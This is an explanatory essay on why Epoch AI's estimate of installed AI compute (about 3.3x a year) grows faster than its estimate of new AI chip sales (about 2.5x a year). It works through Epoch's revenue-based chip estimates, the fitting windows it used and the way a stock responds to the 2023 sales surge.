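# Why Epoch AI's figure for installed AI compute doubles faster than its figure for new AI chip sales

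## The two growth figures and the data behind them

AI chips are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, estimates the total computing power of the world's AI chips. By its estimates, the total doubles every seven months, while the amount that chip sales add each quarter doubles every nine months. These rates seem inconsistent at first because the total is the sum of those additions.

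AI chip sales surged in 2023, and after such a surge, installed compute can grow at a faster rate than sales for some time. The figure for installed compute also covers the surge, while the figure for sales starts after it. Epoch fitted the installed compute figure to quarterly sales, although its title suggests otherwise.

### What Epoch published, and when

The figure for installed compute, which grows faster, is the older of the two. Josh You, Venkat Somala, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson published it on 9 January 2026 in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, part of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series of short analyses. The piece estimates that "total available computing capacity" from the chips of all major designers has grown by about 3.3x per year since 2022. The 90% confidence interval is 2.7x to 4.1x, which corresponds to a doubling time of six to eight months.

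The slower figure came nearly ten months later, on 29 October 2026, when Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* in *Data Insights*. Its title differs from January's only in the number and the word "new", which means that this figure measures the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. That computing power has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024. Epoch gives the same 2.5x on its *Trends in AI* dashboard (version of 5 November 2026) and repeats the nine-month doubling in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (last updated 18 November).

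The later figure also uses more recent data. The January analysis uses Nvidia's results up to October 2025, while Epoch AI had results up to July 2026 for the October analysis.

Over three years, growth of 3.3x a year multiplies a quantity by about 36, while growth of 2.5x a year multiplies it by about 16. The October figure also lies a little below the bottom of the January interval, so scatter in the January data does not obviously explain the gap.

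Both quantities appear for the same period in one place, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Josh You estimated there that the world total tripled during 2025, while the computing power added in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. So the total grew faster than the additions that year, but the gap was much smaller than the one between the two headline figures.

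### Stock, sales and the H100-equivalent

The compute stock is the combined computing power of all AI chips sold up to a given date. Compute sales are the combined computing power of the chips sold in one quarter or one year, which is the amount added to the stock in that period. People often call the stock "installed" compute, but that term is less precise because some chips that have left the factory are not yet running.

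Epoch AI measures both quantities in H100-equivalents (H100e) so that different chips can be added together. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. To convert another type of chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, has a peak speed about 2.3 times the H100's, so one million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e.

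Epoch chose the H100 for convenience. It was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a familiar chip is easier to picture than a count of operations with twenty-odd digits. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because it believes that AI companies now widely use 8-bit number formats to run models and that the major labs also train with them. A different format would change some of the ratios between chips, though in most cases not by much, because a chip's peak speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter. H100e does not measure a chip's performance on real work, which can fall well short of the specification.

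Counting chips without this weighting would give a very different picture of growth. Epoch AI estimates, in data published with the January figure, that Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and slightly fewer, about 1.03 million, in the third quarter of 2025. The total computing power of the chips sold nevertheless rose from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100e, because Nvidia had moved most of its production from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to the much faster Blackwell generation.

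A growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year, so 2.5x means two and a half times as much after twelve months. (It does not mean an increase of 250%, which would be 3.5x.) The doubling time expresses the same thing in months. If the growth factor g stays constant, the doubling time is

12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction is always 8.318. For g = 3.3 the logarithm is 1.194, and 8.318 / 1.194 gives 7.0 months. For g = 2.5 the logarithm is 0.916, and the result is 9.1 months. Epoch's "seven" and "nine" are therefore just the growth factors in another form, and they carry no extra information. They also inherit the assumption of constant growth. A doubling time that comes from an average over several years need not match any particular seven or nine months within them.

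### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Both figures are based on Epoch's AI Chip Sales dataset, an open collection of estimates by designer, chip model and quarter. Epoch released it on 8 January 2026, one day before the seven-month figure, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch put the stock at more than 15 million H100e. The dataset first covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch later added the Chinese designer Cambricon. Epoch has kept updating the dataset, most recently on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips* page.

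Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI has to infer most of the numbers. It does this by estimating chip counts from financial figures. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60% of the total.

Epoch starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from "compute", a category within its data centre business that excludes networking equipment. This revenue was about $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next year, and $102.3 billion in the year after that. It reached $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of the following fiscal year. A little of this revenue comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99%.

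Next, Epoch divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not publish a consistent breakdown, but its executives disclose a good deal on earnings calls. For example, they put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025 and at nearly 70% of data centre compute revenue for the next quarter.

The last input is a price for each chip model, which is probably the least certain part of the method. Nvidia has no public price list for its current chips, so Epoch sets a range using press reports and analysts' estimates. For an H100 or its successor, the H200, the range is $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and the revenue from those sales includes other parts.

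Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips, and the H100e ratio turns that into computing power. For the third quarter of 2025 the estimates for Nvidia look like this:

| Chip | Sales value | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | Compute sales (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 million |
| H20 (a slower version for China) | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 0.003 million |
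| B200 (Blackwell) | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 0.88 million |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1.37 million |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1.03 million | | 2.37 million |

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch converts the chip sales to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. This smooths the quarterly series slightly, which affects the shape of a sudden rise more than growth over several years.

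Epoch's method for the other designers depends on the data available. AMD's figures come from revenue and prices, like Nvidia's. For Google, Epoch takes the AI chip revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and divides it by a price it estimates from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Cambricon's figures come from the units sold in its annual report. Huawei's combine outside analysts' estimates, and Amazon's are now based mainly on a total that Amazon disclosed.

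### How far the estimates can be trusted

Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good test of the method. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. (Huang's slide showed 6 million for Blackwell because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs for the same period.

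The Hopper estimate is about 8% too high and the Blackwell estimate about 15% too low. Epoch suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, that its Blackwell prices may be too high, or that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants than Epoch assumed. Epoch has left the question open because it considers the totals close enough.

The Hopper half of this test is weaker than it looks, because Epoch raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Lower prices would have implied more chips than Huang reported, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. The Blackwell comparison seems more informative, and the model does worse on it.

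If Huang's numbers were exactly right, Epoch's total would rise by about 0.9 million H100e, or some 5% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch estimates chip companies had sold by the end of September 2025. The missing Blackwell chips would add about 1.2 million H100e, at 2.53 H100e each, and the surplus Hoppers would subtract 0.3 million. If cheaper and slower Blackwell variants explain the discrepancy, the correction would be even smaller.

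Epoch's estimate for Amazon was further off. In early January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had received about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon reported a month later. A Trainium2 counts for only about two thirds of an H100, so the excess was about 0.7 million H100e, which happens to offset most of the Nvidia shortfall.

These misses are in line with Epoch AI's stated precision, though Amazon's is somewhat worse. Epoch AI explains that most of the 90% intervals in the dataset span a factor of about two, or about 1.5x in either direction from the central estimate. The intervals for Nvidia are narrower. For example, the table's estimate of 541,000 B300s has an interval of 461,000 to 638,000.

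The 1.5x uncertainty in the estimates is not directly comparable to the gap between the growth factors of 3.3x and 2.5x. If every quarterly estimate were too low by a third, the stock and the sales would both be too low by a third, and neither growth factor would change. Only an error that changes over time can distort growth. The Blackwell shortfall is such an error, because Nvidia sold no Blackwell chips before late 2024, and correcting it would make recent growth slightly faster. For drift alone to turn 2.5x into 3.3x over three years, the estimates at the end of the period would have to be off by a factor of 2.3 relative to those at the start. The error in the total was not close to that large in either test.

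## What the 3.3x trend was fitted to

Errors in the chip estimates are too small to explain the gap between 3.3x and 2.5x, so most of it must come from differences in what Epoch measured and over which years. The January analysis is confusing on this point because its headline and its method concern different quantities.

### Total capacity in the headline, quarterly sales in the method

In its headline, Epoch AI presents 3.3x as the growth in the total computing capacity available from AI chips, which is the compute stock. In the method note under the chart, however, it says it fitted the trend to "the quarterly quantities of AI compute sold". It also describes the regression variable as the number of H100-equivalents sold each quarter. The 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x comes from the same regression.

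If the method note is right, Epoch's 3.3x and 2.5x figures both measure growth in sales, not growth in the installed stock. They differ mainly in the quarters they cover, with only January's figure including the surge of 2023.

Epoch seems to have had the stock in mind as well. In the limitations, it mentions "our cumulative totals" when it discusses chip designers missing from the early data. It also considers depreciation, which reduces a stock of chips but doesn't affect how many new ones companies sell.

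Epoch AI may have reused the headline from an earlier piece with different data, but this is a guess. The earlier piece, which covered only Nvidia, opens with almost the same sentence but gives a growth factor of 2.3x per year since 2019. Its table shows cumulative computing power, so a sentence about the total suits it. The table in the January piece shows quarterly sales instead.

Sales have not grown at a steady rate, though the type of trend Epoch fitted makes this hard to see. If they had grown steadily for many years, the stock of installed compute would grow at the same rate as sales, and swapping the two quantities would do little harm.

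### How a log-linear fit works

When a quantity grows by the same factor each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Doubling sales adds 0.693 (ln 2) to the logarithm, whether they go from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e or from 2 million to 4 million. A log-linear fit is the straight line that best matches the logarithms.

The calculation starts with the total H100e sold in each quarter. Call the natural logarithm of that total y, and number the quarters t. The best line is the one that makes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible, and its slope is

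b = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y. The slope is the average rise in the logarithm per quarter. A year has four quarters, so the annual growth factor is

g = e^(4b)

The seven quarters from the start of 2024 to September 2025 are a convenient example. Epoch did not publish this fit. This fit and the ones that follow apply Epoch's method to the table on its January page. Numbering the quarters from the middle one makes t̄ zero, so the top of the fraction is the sum of t × y.

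| Quarter | t | Sales (thousand H100e) | y = ln(sales) | t × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | −3 | 925 | 6.83 | −20.49 |
| Q2 2024 | −2 | 1,119 | 7.02 | −14.04 |
| Q3 2024 | −1 | 1,361 | 7.22 | −7.22 |
| Q4 2024 | 0 | 1,903 | 7.55 | 0 |
| Q1 2025 | 1 | 2,718 | 7.91 | 7.91 |
| Q2 2025 | 2 | 3,047 | 8.02 | 16.04 |
| Q3 2025 | 3 | 3,892 | 8.27 | 24.80 |

The last column adds up to 7.00 and the squares of t add up to 28, so b is 7.00 / 28 = 0.250. At that slope, the logarithm rises by 1.00 over four quarters. Since e^1.00 is about 2.7, sales grew about 2.7x per year over this window.

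A cruder method uses only the first and last quarters. Sales rose 4.2-fold in six quarters, which is 2.6x per year. The fit is usually better because it uses every quarter, but the quarters at either end affect the slope most and the middle one has no effect. An unusual figure in the first or last quarter can therefore change the result considerably.

### The same table with different windows

Epoch's table begins in the first quarter of 2022, and the last quarter with complete data is the third quarter of 2025. The result depends heavily on where the fit starts and ends:

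| Quarters in the fit | Growth factor | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9x | 3.6x to 4.2x | 6.1 months |
| Q1 2022 to Q4 2025 (last quarter incomplete) | 3.4x | 2.9x to 4.0x | 6.8 months |
| Q3 2023 to Q3 2025 | 3.1x | 2.8x to 3.5x | 7.3 months |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7x | 2.5x to 3.0x | 8.3 months |

In January's data alone, starting in 2024 instead of 2022 lowers the growth factor from 3.9x to 2.7x. The lower figure is close to the 2.5x that Epoch published in October from more recent data.

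A straight line has only one slope, so a fit that starts in 2022 averages over very different growth rates. According to the table, sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, and from 2024 on they grew at less than half that rate. The 3.9x lies between the two rates and describes neither period well.

The 3.9x line fits individual quarters poorly. For the first quarter of 2023, it gives 169,000 H100e, while the table has 117,000. A year later, actual sales were 925,000, well above the line's 658,000. By the third quarter of 2025, sales were below the line again, at 3.9 million H100e compared with 5.0 million. A forecast that extended this line into 2026 would start almost 30% too high and then rise too steeply.

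Coverage also makes the trend steeper, because Epoch's table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024.

The confidence intervals reflect little of this. Epoch calculates its interval from the standard error of the slope, which depends on how widely the quarters scatter around the line. The usual formula treats each quarter's deviation as independent of its neighbours'. Here the deviations come in runs, as one would expect when a straight line is fitted to a bent series. All eight quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2025 are above the 3.9x line. The intervals for the whole window and for 2024 onward do not overlap, so the choice of window matters more than the scatter that the intervals measure.

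### The incomplete last quarter

The complete quarters since 2022 give 3.9x, and Epoch published 3.3x. The difference probably comes from the end of the series.

Epoch's table has a sixteenth quarter, the last of 2025, and marks most of its entries as incomplete. The Nvidia entries stop on 26 October and the Google entries on 2 November, and there are none for AMD. What remains adds up to 1.55 million H100e, 60% less than in the quarter before. Because this quarter is at the edge of the window, it has as much weight as any in the fit, and including it lowers the growth factor from 3.9x to 3.4x. (The first quarter of 2022 is incomplete too, but dropping it leaves the 3.9x unchanged.)

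Epoch does not say whether it included the incomplete quarter, but its published interval of 2.7x to 4.1x suggests that it did. Fitting only the complete quarters gives an interval of 3.6x to 4.2x, which excludes 3.3x. Adding the incomplete quarter gives 2.9x to 4.0x, which is much closer to the published interval.

Excluding the Amazon and Huawei entries for the last quarter of 2025, which Epoch does not mark as incomplete, gives an even closer match. The fit is then 3.3x with an interval of 2.7x to 4.0x, nearly what Epoch published. The original data may have lacked those entries, since Epoch generated most of the estimates in the table on 28 January 2026, nineteen days after it published the analysis. I would not put much weight on this, because other small revisions could have had a similar effect.

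If Epoch included the incomplete quarter, then 3.3x is too low even as a growth factor for sales since 2022. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated the stock at roughly 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 and roughly 20 million at the end of December, which implies sales of about 4 million that quarter. Using 4 million instead of 1.55 million for the quarter gives 3.7x, a doubling time of 6.4 months. The change of window therefore has a larger effect than the gap between the two published figures suggests.

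### Whether 3.3x describes the stock anyway

The headline may still be roughly true of the stock, even though Epoch's method did not test it.

Fitting a line to the running total of quarterly sales gives 5.1x for the complete quarters and 4.8x with the incomplete quarter included. Both are well above the top of Epoch's interval, so Epoch almost certainly did not get 3.3x this way.

But those results are not good estimates of stock growth either. The running total starts from zero in January 2022 and omits all earlier chips, so its early growth mostly reflects the count having just begun. Epoch notes in *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset's documentation, that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. Chips from before 2022 therefore add little to today's stock, but they were a large part of the total in 2022, so leaving them out greatly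 affects a fit that starts that year.

Epoch AI's earlier Nvidia piece, which found that Nvidia's stock grew an average of 2.3x a year from 2019 on, allows a rough correction. If the stock grew at that rate in 2022, sales that year would equal 1.3 times the stock at the start of the year. The January table lists about 270,000 H100e of Nvidia sales for 2022, so the starting stock would be about 210,000 H100e. Adding this to every running total lowers the fit to 3.5x for the complete quarters, or 3.4x with the incomplete one.

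The starting stock of 210,000 H100e is a rough estimate, since growth in 2022 may not have matched the average. But with the incomplete quarter included, any starting stock between 150,000 and 300,000 H100e gives a growth rate between 3.2x and 3.7x, so 3.3x is a reasonable average for the growth of the stock from 2022 to 2025. The agreement seems to be partly luck, because the incomplete quarter lowered the sales trend to about the growth rate of the stock.

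### From "compute stock growth" to "new compute growth"

Epoch has since changed the figure's label. In April 2026, its *Trends in AI* dashboard showed "compute stock growth" of 3.4x per year. By 5 November, the dashboard instead showed "New compute growth" of 2.5x per year.

Most of the drop between the two dates' dashboard figures probably comes from the later figure leaving out 2022 and 2023, rather than from a sharp slowdown over the summer. Epoch AI compares the 2.5x with growth of roughly 6x in 2023, so the slowdown it describes came around the start of 2024. In its October summary, it also mentions some evidence of further slowing since then, though not statistically significant evidence.

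The new label is clearer, though "capacity" still has two meanings in Epoch AI's titles. In the October title, "new global AI computing capacity" means sales. In another analysis, published in November, "compute capacity" means all chips sold to date, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That capacity grew 2.6x in the year ending in the second quarter of 2026.

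Other publications have repeated the January headline without qualification. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index 2026 gives 3.3x as the growth of global AI computing capacity, alongside a total equivalent to 17.1 million H100s. The 3.3x figure is defensible as an average for past years, but it would be too high as a forecast because the stock has since grown more slowly. At 3.3x, 17.1 million H100e would become 56 million in a year, compared with 44 million at the more recent 2.6x.

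The nine-month doubling time has also been applied to the installed total. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips, and that this number would double roughly every nine months. They cited Epoch for the 20 million, but Epoch's figure counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Their article appeared two months before Epoch's October analysis, so the source of the nine months is unclear. It is still close to the stock's recent doubling time, which is 8.7 months at a growth rate of 2.6x per year.

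## How a total can grow faster than the additions to it

The compute stock can grow faster than sales even though sales are the only addition to it. Sales growth depends on how this year's sales compare with last year's, while stock growth depends on how they compare with all earlier sales combined. After a surge, that earlier total is still small relative to current sales, so another year of sales increases the stock by a large factor.

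Economists keep the same kind of accounts for machines and buildings. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a statistical manual, treats a stock as accumulated investment, corrected for retirement and lost efficiency. Stevens (1989), in *A Substitute for the Capital Stock Variable in Investment Functions*, gives the usual equation:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) K(t−1)

Here K is the stock, I is the investment during the period, and δ is the share of the old stock that wears out. Chips stay in the compute stock even after they stop working, so δ is zero and this year's stock equals last year's stock plus this year's sales.

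### A surge in invented numbers

Suppose the stock starts at 0.2 units and sales over the next five years are 1, 6, 15, 37.5 and 93.75 units. Sales grow 6x from the first year to the second, then 2.5x in each later year. The amounts are invented, but the growth factors are roughly those Epoch AI gives for 2023 and for the period since 2024.

| Year | Sales | Sales growth | Stock at end of year | Stock growth |
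|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1.2 | 6x |
| 2 | 6 | 6x | 7.2 | 6x |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5x | 22.2 | 3.08x |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 59.7 | 2.69x |
| 5 | 93.75 | 2.5x | 153.45 | 2.57x |

Sales growth drops to 2.5x in year 3, but stock growth takes several years to come down. If sales had always grown 2.5x a year and had also reached 6 in year 2, earlier sales would have been larger than in the table (2.4 the year before, 0.96 the year before that, and so on), and the stock at the end of year 2 would have been 10. Adding 15 in year 3 would have made it 25, or 2.5 times as much. In the table the stock is only 7.2, because sales rose so quickly that little had accumulated beforehand, so adding the same 15 makes it about 3.1 times as large.

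From then on, the stock in the table is always 2.8 below the stock in the imagined history. It is 22.2 instead of 25, then 59.7 instead of 62.5, then 153.45 instead of 156.25. As the stock grows, the missing 2.8 matters less. It is 28% of the imagined stock in year 2 and under 2% in year 5.

This also limits how much more the stock can grow than sales. At the end of year 2 the stock is 1.2 times that year's sales, and with steady 2.5x sales growth it approaches 1.67 times annual sales. Its growth since year 2 can therefore never be more than 1.67 / 1.2, or about 1.39, times that of sales. By year 5 the stock has grown 21.3-fold since year 2 and sales 15.6-fold, so the ratio is already about 1.36.

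The stock's growth rate falls throughout the last three years of the table, although sales rise every year. The same thing happens in epidemics. *Alternative graphical displays for the monitoring of epidemic outbreaks* (Perneger, Kevorkian and colleagues, 2020) divides each day's new COVID-19 deaths by the total up to the day before. This ratio stays constant only if growth is exponential. In most of the countries studied, it fell from the start, even while daily deaths were still rising. A falling growth rate in a total is therefore weak evidence that the additions to it are shrinking.

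### The yearly rule

The stock growth column doesn't depend on the amounts in the table. It follows from the growth factors alone.

Call the current stock K, and say it grew by a factor of G over the last year. A year ago it was K/G, so the last year's sales were K − K/G, or K(1 − 1/G). If sales now grow by a factor of q, next year's sales will be qK(1 − 1/G). Adding them to K and dividing by K gives next year's stock growth:

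next G = 1 + q(1 − 1/G)

With G = 6 and q = 2.5, this is 1 + 2.5 × 5/6 = 3.08, as in the table. Using 3.08 as the new G gives 2.69, and using 2.69 gives 2.57.

To find where the sequence settles, set next year's G equal to this year's. The equation then rearranges to

(G − 1)(G − q) = 0

so there are two possible resting points. G = 1 is a stock to which nobody adds anything. The other is G = q, where stock and sales grow equally fast. Subtracting q from both sides of the rule shows how the stock gets there:

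next G − q = (G − q) / G

Each year, the gap between stock growth and sales growth is the previous year's gap divided by the previous year's stock growth. In the example, the gap starts at 3.5, then falls to 0.58 (3.5 ÷ 6), 0.19 (0.58 ÷ 3.08) and 0.07 (0.19 ÷ 2.69). As long as sales keep growing, the gap shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so stock growth approaches q from above or below and never passes it.

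If a constant share δ of the old stock were scrapped each year, stock growth would still settle at q, and the gap would shrink by a further factor of 1 − δ each year.

### How long the gap lasts

Sales happen throughout the year, so a continuous version is better for finding the settling time. From here on, g means the continuous growth rate of sales, not the growth factor it stood for in the doubling-time formula. The rate is the natural logarithm of that factor, so for a factor of 2.5, g is 0.916 per year.

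Let r be sales divided by the stock, with sales expressed as an annual rate at that moment. Because the stock grows only through sales, r is also the stock's own continuous growth rate. Sales, the top of the fraction, grow at rate g. The stock, at the bottom, grows at rate r. The fraction therefore grows at the difference between them, and its change over time is

r′ = r(g − r)

If r is above g, it falls. If it is below g, it rises. This is the logistic equation, better known as a model of a population whose growth slows as it approaches the limit of its resources. The yearly rule belongs to the same family. Writing x for G − 1 turns it into

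next x = qx / (1 + x)

which is a form of the Beverton-Holt equation, a yearly population model used in fisheries. Cortés, Navarro-Quiles and colleagues (2019), in *A probabilistic analysis of a Beverton-Holt type discrete model*, show that an equation of this type gives the values of a logistic curve at yearly intervals. They solve it by working with 1/x, which makes the equation linear.

The same trick works for r. Its reciprocal, w = 1/r, is the stock divided by current sales, or how many years of sales at the current rate the stock amounts to. It obeys

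w′ = 1 − gw

and the solution is

w − 1/g = (w₀ − 1/g) e^(−gt)

where w₀ is the ratio at the start. The ratio approaches 1/g, and its distance from 1/g halves every ln 2 / g years, which is the doubling time of sales. The invented example shows why the two times are the same. A surge leaves the stock short by a fixed amount, and each time sales double, that amount is half as large relative to sales.

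With sales growing 2.5x a year, the halving time is 9.1 months. Suppose sales and stock have both been growing 6x a year and the growth of sales then drops to 2.5x:

| Months after the drop | Stock, in months of current sales | Stock growth at that moment, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6.0x |
| 9 | 9.9 | 3.4x |
| 18 | 11.5 | 2.8x |
| 27 | 12.3 | 2.7x |
| 36 | 12.7 | 2.6x |
| Eventually | 13.1 | 2.5x |

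The halving applies to the middle column. The growth factor in the last column falls faster at first, and most of its drop happens within nine months.

Year-on-year stock growth falls more slowly than this because each figure covers the previous twelve months. In this smooth version, it is 3.9x for the first full year after the drop, then 2.9x and 2.6x. In the yearly example, it is 3.08x for the first year because total sales for that year grow only 2.5x. In the smooth version, growth in the sales rate drops at the start of the year, and that year's total sales are still about 3.5 times the previous year's. Real data could resemble either version, depending on when in the year the slowdown came.

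A past surge therefore lifts stock growth above sales growth only for a time, provided sales grow steadily afterwards. The gap never closes completely, but after three years of sales growing at 2.5x it is less than 0.1x, which would be very hard to detect in estimates as uncertain as Epoch's. A gap that stayed large for many years would need another cause, such as sales growth that keeps slowing. Each further slowdown lowers the rate that stock growth is approaching and widens the gap again.

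### Steady growth, a large old stock and flat sales

If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear when there has been no surge. Suppose sales have always grown by a factor of q. The stock is then the latest year's sales S plus all the earlier, smaller ones:

S(1 + 1/q + 1/q² + …) = S × q/(q − 1)

At 2.5x this is 1.67 times the latest year's sales. Because that multiple never changes, stock and sales grow at the same rate.

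*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gets the same result for production that fluctuates at random around a steady trend. In the long run, cumulative production grows as fast as production, but more smoothly. If production grew 2.5x a year, the paper's approximate formula implies that the total's growth rate would fluctuate about two thirds as much as production's. The paper's data on 51 products and technologies mostly fit these results. For transistors, production and the cumulative total both grew about 1.8x a year, and for solar modules both grew about 1.37x.

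Some of this agreement comes from how the starting total was estimated. Records rarely go back to a product's first year, so Lafond and colleagues divided the first recorded year's production by its average growth rate, which assumes that earlier growth was steady too. *Aggregate Capital Stock Estimations for 122 Countries* (Berlemann and Wesselhöft, 2017) uses nearly the same method for national capital stocks, but divides by the growth rate plus the depreciation rate. The 0.2 in the invented example comes from Lafond and colleagues' formula. Growth of 6x a year is an increase of 500%, or 5, and dividing first-year sales of 1 by 5 gives 0.2.

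Laser diodes fit less well. Their production grew about 2.0x a year on average, and the cumulative total grew about 2.3x. Production was unusually erratic. An early burst of production could explain the difference, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Leaving out the starting stock makes the total grow faster than sales even when sales have grown steadily. A count that begins at zero has infinite growth in its first year, so 1/G is zero and the rule gives growth of 1 + q in the second. If sales grow 2.5x a year, the counted total grows 3.5x in the second year, 2.8x in the third and 2.6x in the fourth. The uncorrected running total from January 2022 had this problem.

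A large old stock has the opposite effect. *The Accumulation of Physical Capital*, a section of an economics textbook, gives the example of adding 10 to a stock, which is growth of 10% if the stock is 100 but only 1% if it is 1,000. Suppose the stock starts at 100 and sales are 10 in the first year, then grow 2.5x a year. The stock grows 1.10x in the first year, then 1.23x, 1.46x, 1.79x, 2.10x, 2.31x and 2.42x. Sales grow faster than the stock for years, and the gap lasts much longer than in the surge example because the distance between w and 1/g still halves every nine months but starts out far larger. At the end of the first year the stock is 110, whereas with steady growth it would have been about 17.

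Flat sales are a harder test of the claim that the gap is temporary, because the gap then closes slowly. If sales stay at 6 a year after the end of year 2 in the surge example, when the stock is 7.2, the stock rises to 13.2, 19.2, 25.2 and 31.2 over the next four years, growing by 83%, 45%, 31% and 24%. The stock gains the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling towards zero, the growth rate of sales. Flat sales have no doubling time, so the gap has no fixed halving time. Under the solution that Cortés and colleagues give for this case, the stock grows by 1 / (0.2 + n) in the nth year of flat sales, which is still almost 10% in the tenth year.

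If sales shrink, the gap between the growth rates of the stock and of sales becomes permanent. For example, sales might halve every year, from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and so on. If nothing is scrapped, the stock cannot fall, so it rises towards 13.2 while sales continue to drop by 50% a year.

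## The 2023 sales surge and the compute stock since

The real surge came after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. AI companies needed much more computing power to train models and run them for users. Nvidia had started shipping the H100, a much faster chip, by October 2022, so it was already on sale when demand rose sharply.

### Chip sales during 2023

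Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew roughly 6x during 2023. The quarterly table it published in January shows where the growth came from. The figures below are in thousands of H100e. The A100 is Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, and each Nvidia column includes the versions for China.

| Quarter | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 | Google | Total | Total compared with previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
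| Q4 2022 | 45 | 32 | 14 (incomplete) | 91 | 1.2x |
| Q1 2023 | 28 | 64 | 25 | 117 | 1.3x |
| Q2 2023 | 29 | 183 | 33 | 245 | 2.1x |
| Q3 2023 | 26 | 316 | 51 | 394 | 1.6x |
| Q4 2023 | 8 | 442 | 84 | 534 | 1.4x |

Growth of 6x a year is about 1.57x a quarter, and 2.5x a year is about 1.26x a quarter. Sales grew fastest in the second quarter of 2023, when they more than doubled. Growth had slowed by the end of the year, and in the first quarter of 2024 the combined sales of Nvidia and Google rose 1.3x, close to the later trend.

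Nvidia accounted for 84% of the increase between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023. Over that year, its quarterly sales of AI chips rose 2.7x, from about 174,000 to 466,000. The average chip also became 2.2 times as powerful, because sales shifted from the A100, which counts as 0.32 H100e, to the H100. Together these changes raised Nvidia's compute sales 5.8x.

Most of the increase still came from higher spending. By the cost estimates in Epoch AI's table, customers spent $2.5 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and $11.4 billion a year later, 4.6 times as much. Those estimates are based on a price of $25,000 for every H100. With the higher prices Epoch assumes for those years, spending rose a little over 5x. Computing power per dollar therefore improved by between 10% and 30%.

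Demand may have been growing even faster than sales. Epoch AI mentions reports of a widespread H100 shortage in 2023, and during a shortage sales depend on how many chips the manufacturer can deliver. In October, US export rules stopped sales of the H800, the version of the H100 made for China. H800 sales fell from 57,000 H100e in the third quarter to 20,000 in the fourth, but total sales kept rising.

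The switch from the A100 to the H100 could raise Nvidia's compute sales only once. By the end of 2023, the A100 and its Chinese version made up less than 2% of those sales, so the H100 had almost no A100 sales left to replace. For most of 2024, Nvidia could increase its compute sales only by selling more chips. The next jump in chip speed came when Blackwell chips went on sale late that year.

### Sales and stock by year

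The yearly totals for 2022 to 2024 are sums of the quarterly entries. For 2025, the table uses rounded figures that Josh You of Epoch AI published in May 2026. Sales and stock are in millions of H100e.

| Year | Sales | Sales growth | Stock at end of year | Stock growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6x | 1.57 | 5.6x |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 4.1x | 6.88 | 4.4x |
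| 2025 | 13 to 14 | 2.7x | about 20 | about 3x |

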